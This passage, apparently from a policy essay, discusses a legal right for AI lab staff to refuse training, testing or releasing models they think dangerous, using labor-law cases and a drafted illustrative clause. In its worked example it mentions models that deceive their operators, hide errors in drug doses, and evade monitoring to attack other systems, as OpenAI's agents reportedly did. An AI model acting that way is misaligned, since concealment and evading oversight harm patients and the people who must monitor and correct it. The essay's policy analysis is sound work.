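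The court in *Pierce* did not want to settle a scientific dispute between doctors, and a court would have even more reason to hesitate over a dispute about AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The companies were talking about different models and safeguards, so both may have been right. But if two leading developers reach such different conclusions, a judge would struggle to tell which fears are justified.

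Under a reasonable-belief test, a judge may only need to decide whether a reasonable person with the researcher's evidence could have thought the task dangerous. Disagreement among competent experts would therefore usually help the researcher, but it might help too much. Many experts worry about AI in general, and if their worry were enough, an employee could refuse to work on any advanced model.

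In *Rodgers*, the court found that a general fear of the coronavirus did not make a large, nearly empty factory an imminent danger. In *Gateway Coal*, miners needed objective evidence of a present hazard. A law for AI staff could similarly require evidence about the particular model or its safeguards, which an employee who had only read that AI might cause human extinction would lack. The researcher has some such evidence, since both sides accept that the tests found deception and disagree only about what it means.

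Sometimes even the best experts say that nobody knows whether the work is dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring defaults to a pause when staff can't resolve this kind of doubt. If an automated alert indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under Ontario's refusal law, by contrast, work can go on unless an inspector finds that harm is likely. The OpenAI rule shows that a developer can treat uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that every doubt should stop work, because pausing one activity for an afternoon is much less disruptive than delaying a release for months.

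### A colleague who will do it instead

A researcher's refusal to start a training run protects nobody if a colleague starts it that afternoon. The comparison with *Whirlpool* is weakest here, because a refusal meant to protect the public usually works only if it delays or changes the task.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, the former OpenAI researcher Saunders expresses distrust of decisions that rest on predicted consequences, noting that people had plausible arguments of this kind for joining the Manhattan Project. Saunders recommends that people follow principles that still make sense if their view of the world turns out to be wrong. The objection that someone else will do the work anyway is also a prediction, and if every member of a team believes it, nobody will refuse. But this is advice on how individuals should act, and it does not explain why an employer should have to keep paying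 someone who follows it.

A better reason is that other people can learn from a refusal. Under Ontario's procedure, the employer must explain the refusal to the colleague who takes over. If that colleague also refuses, and then another does, the manager learns that the worry is not peculiar to one person. If the colleague goes ahead, they have at least made the decision knowing about the objection.

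The company also cannot easily argue both that refusal achieves nothing and that it is ruinously expensive. If fifty people can start the run, tolerating one refusal costs the company little, but if only one person can, that person's refusal may well prevent harm. A legislator might still think the right would be useless in some cases and expensive in others, but a refusal could also cause only a short delay and lead somebody to look at the evidence again.

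### What would happen to evaluation teams

A refusal right could weaken safety testing if the most careful people used it to leave. Suppose five of ten evaluators think a model is unsafe and decline to sign the report. If the company moves them to other work, the five who remain will find it easier to agree, and their next report may be less critical.

However, careful people can already resign. Axios reported in August that four people who had held senior ethics or safety roles at OpenAI had recently left, and that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would go if the company did not pause. The article does not give reasons for the four departures, so it does not show that a refusal right would have kept any of them. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind according to Biddle, might have left even with such a right. But the right would at least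 give an employee who objects to a single task a way to stay.

The effect of a refusal depends largely on what happens afterward. A company that keeps the objector on the evaluation team, and keeps the written objection with the report, loses that person's signature but still benefits from their criticism. An objector who moves to an unrelated product can no longer see the test results.

The right to refuse also needs a different limit for evaluators than for other staff, because finding dangerous behavior is their job. A law could borrow the Canadian exception for dangers that are a normal part of the job. In Ontario, that exception also applies to residential care staff, according to SCFP 4155's *Work Refusal Process* (2020). Evaluators could still refuse a test with poor containment, and after July they have good reason to ask what the model will be able to reach.

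### Refusal as a bargaining tool

Employers may worry that staff will claim work is dangerous when they want something else. For example, thirty engineers who wanted a raise would have a strong bargaining position if they called the model unsafe the week before a big release.

The "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have considered make this worry understandable. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, participants would keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice the strike. A refusal right would not protect this form of industrial action, because a person who invokes the right has to tell the employer what they will not do and why.

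Good faith is harder to judge when motives are mixed. An engineer might honestly fear the model and also want a raise. The best safeguard is probably to ask the engineer what change would end the refusal. "Disconnect the model from the internet" is a safety demand, and the company can meet it without raising anyone's pay. If the engineer raises a new objection every time the company resolves the last one, a judge may reasonably become suspicious. But the right is meant to allow some hard bargaining over safety, as when a driver refuses to leave until somebody repairs the brakes.

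### Whether well-paid staff need protection

Lovely writes that AI researchers can command pay packages of up to a billion dollars. Few receive close to that, but many earn enough to survive a period without work. A legislature with limited time might reasonably think the guards Hilgert describes, who lost their jobs after asking for bulletproof vests, need help more urgently.

Highly paid employees can still be pressured, though. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a discussion with students about what might happen if they objected to a task at work, including how a threat of dismissal can make an objector comply, especially one with a mortgage or a family. Well-paid people often have expensive mortgages, and AI staff may also have a lot of unvested equity. Lovely reports that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google increased their pay and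 stock awards, and they stayed. This suggests that rich people also respond to financial incentives, although we can't tell how much the money mattered to the founders. A law against dismissal would not have stopped Google from offering it.

More importantly, this kind of refusal right exists mainly to protect the people who might get hurt. A railroad inspector's salary does not affect whether a cracked rail will derail a train. Likewise, if a model endangers hospital patients, they are no safer because the employee who noticed the danger owns valuable shares.

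### What happens when AI does the research

AI staff can put pressure on their employers partly because they are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind may struggle to train new people before their knowledge is out of date, because the technology changes so fast. Lovely expects this advantage to disappear if AI systems learn to do all the research, because companies could then buy computer chips instead of hiring people. He wrote that some people thought this could happen in 2026, but he expected it to take longer.

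A refusal will become less effective well before that point. Once a manager can tell an AI agent to start the training run, a researcher's refusal may delay it by only a few minutes. Requiring the company to explain the refusal to the researcher's replacement would be pointless if the replacement were not human. OpenAI already uses automated systems to investigate suspicious behavior by its models and expects models to "soon drive most security work", so fewer employees may see the evidence that would lead them to object.

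Automation would also make it easier for a company to respect a refusal, since it would no longer need that employee for the task, but it might not need the employee for anything else either. Today a company may tolerate a valuable objector even if no law requires it, as Google apparently did with the Group of Nine. An objector whom a machine can replace has much less protection beyond what the law provides.

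Workers' refusals would still matter wherever the law required a human decision. A legislature could forbid a company to release a model until a named, qualified employee had approved it, much as some railroad procedures keep a track closed until an inspector approves it. Even if an AI agent did all the testing and wrote the report, the company would still need that employee's approval. The company might look for someone more willing to approve the model, so the law would have to specify who was qualified and protect that person from dismissal for refusing.

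### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines parts of the existing laws and proposals. It is only an illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

1. An employee or contractor of a frontier developer may refuse to train, test, approve or release a model if specific evidence gives them reason to believe that the model or its safeguards could fail, and that the task therefore creates a real danger of death or serious injury to anyone.
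2. An employer may not require people to sign a safety conclusion they do not hold. It must keep any written objection with the report and may not remove the objector from safety work because of it.
3. Where possible, a person who refuses a task because of danger must first tell the employer in writing what the danger is, what evidence supports it, and what change would end the refusal.
4. The employer may give that person other suitable work at the same pay. It may give the refused task to a qualified colleague after explaining the refusal and the reasons for it.
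5. If they still disagree after two working days, either side may ask the state to appoint an outside reviewer, who has 20 working days to report. The person may keep refusing unless the reviewer finds that there is no real danger.
6. A reasonable belief remains protected even if it turns out to be wrong.
7. An employer that punishes a protected refusal must restore the job, with back pay, legal costs, and all the equity that would have vested in the meantime. No contract may waive these rights.

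The trigger comes mainly from the seamen's law, but its requirement of specific evidence comes from *Gateway Coal*. The rule on signatures builds on the example in *Pierce* of an engineer ordered by his employer to falsify his conclusions. The written notice and the ban on waivers are adapted from the railroad law, whose text OSHA reproduces. Protection for reasonable mistakes follows *Whirlpool* and *Oudahar*. The equity remedy comes from changes AIWI and CARMA proposed to the federal whistleblower bill.

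The trigger could instead use SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a similar threshold appears in that framework, which OpenAI (2026) published to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. But employees would struggle to apply such a threshold, and transport workers do not have to estimate how many people could be harmed before refusing work. The illustrative clause therefore covers danger to even one person, although this would allow more refusals.

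The rule on reassignment comes from Ontario, where the school board PVNCCDSB has a guide to the procedure, *The Work Refusal Process* (2026). Reassignment would be easy for an AI company because the researcher could study the deceptions from the same desk.

Outside review is the least tested part. The METR inquiry suggests that independent experts can learn a good deal about unreleased models if a company gives them access. The investigators took about 20 working days, starting about a week before OpenAI described the attack at a conference on August 5 and publishing their report on August 26. But OpenAI invited them and limited their inquiry to the events of one week in July. In a dispute over a refusal, the company should not choose the reviewer or the questions.

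Reviewers would also have a harder job than those investigators, who were explaining something that had already happened. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reviewers could then compare a new model against past investigations.

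If the reviewer cannot tell whether the danger is real, the clause lets the researcher keep refusing. Under Ontario's rule, the researcher would probably have to return to work. The company can tolerate the more generous default because it applies only to the person who refused. The company can still give the task to someone else, and the reviewer cannot stop it.

### The researcher's tasks under the clause

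Before the training run, the researcher would tell the manager in writing that the model deceives its operators, attach the test results, and ask the company to wait for an explanation or train the model on isolated computers. If the company agreed to isolate the model, the researcher would probably have to start the run. If the company insisted on internet access, the researcher could argue that the model might evade its monitoring and attack other systems, as OpenAI's agents did. The researcher would still have to explain how this could injure someone. The deceptions alone might not be enough, but evidence that the model had already tried to enter a hospital's network probably would be.

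The safety report would be simpler because no one would have to forecast anything and no reviewer would be necessary. The researcher does not believe the model is safe enough to release, so the company could not order the researcher to sign. A colleague who agreed with the conclusion could sign instead, but the researcher's objection would stay with the report and the researcher would stay on the team. Executives could ignore the objection, but they could not later say they had never seen it.

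The researcher would have the strongest claim of danger when refusing to release the model, especially if tests showed that it hid errors in drug doses and a hospital was about to use it. For a general release, the researcher would rely on the unexplained deceptions and on OpenAI's decision to shelve a model with a similar problem. The company would reply that it had better safeguards, and the reviewer might well be unable to tell who was right. The researcher could then keep refusing, but a colleague might have released the model weeks earlier.

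If the company fired the researcher anyway, the equity rule could matter more than back pay. Suppose the researcher earned $25,000 a month and was fired two months before shares worth $600,000 were due to vest. If a court reinstated the researcher after six months, ordinary back pay would be $150,000, and the equity rule would add the shares. Without that rule, a company could avoid most of the cost of losing the case by firing objectors shortly before their equity vested.

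### What the clause leaves unprotected

An employee who thinks that nobody should build more powerful AI could not use the clause, because that belief does not depend on evidence about a particular model. Jacob Coxon's fear that competition would later lead Anthropic to cut corners would not qualify either. The clause would also exclude many of the DeepMind staff who object to military work, because a weapon that kills its intended targets has not failed. An engineer who refuses to help build such a weapon would need a right based on conscience. Liguori's complaint about too little human oversight comes closer to qualifying, since poor oversight could let a targeting system kill the wrong people.

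The clause also doesn't cover harms that aren't physical. An evaluator who foresaw only that AI agents would steal another company's data would have to rely on a law such as California's and show that the test was illegal. The same is true of an engineer who fears that a model will help a government spy on its critics.

Some dangers build up through many tasks that each look harmless. One engineer prepares the data, another makes the training software faster, and a third fixes a fault in the computers. Each may be unable to show that their own task creates a real danger, even if the finished model does.

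The public's safety would still depend on what other people did after a refusal. The company could find a colleague willing to do the work, finish the training run, and release the model while the reviewer was still reading the test results. Preventing this would require giving the reviewer power to order a pause, and companies would oppose that power much more strongly than a rule about whom they may fire.
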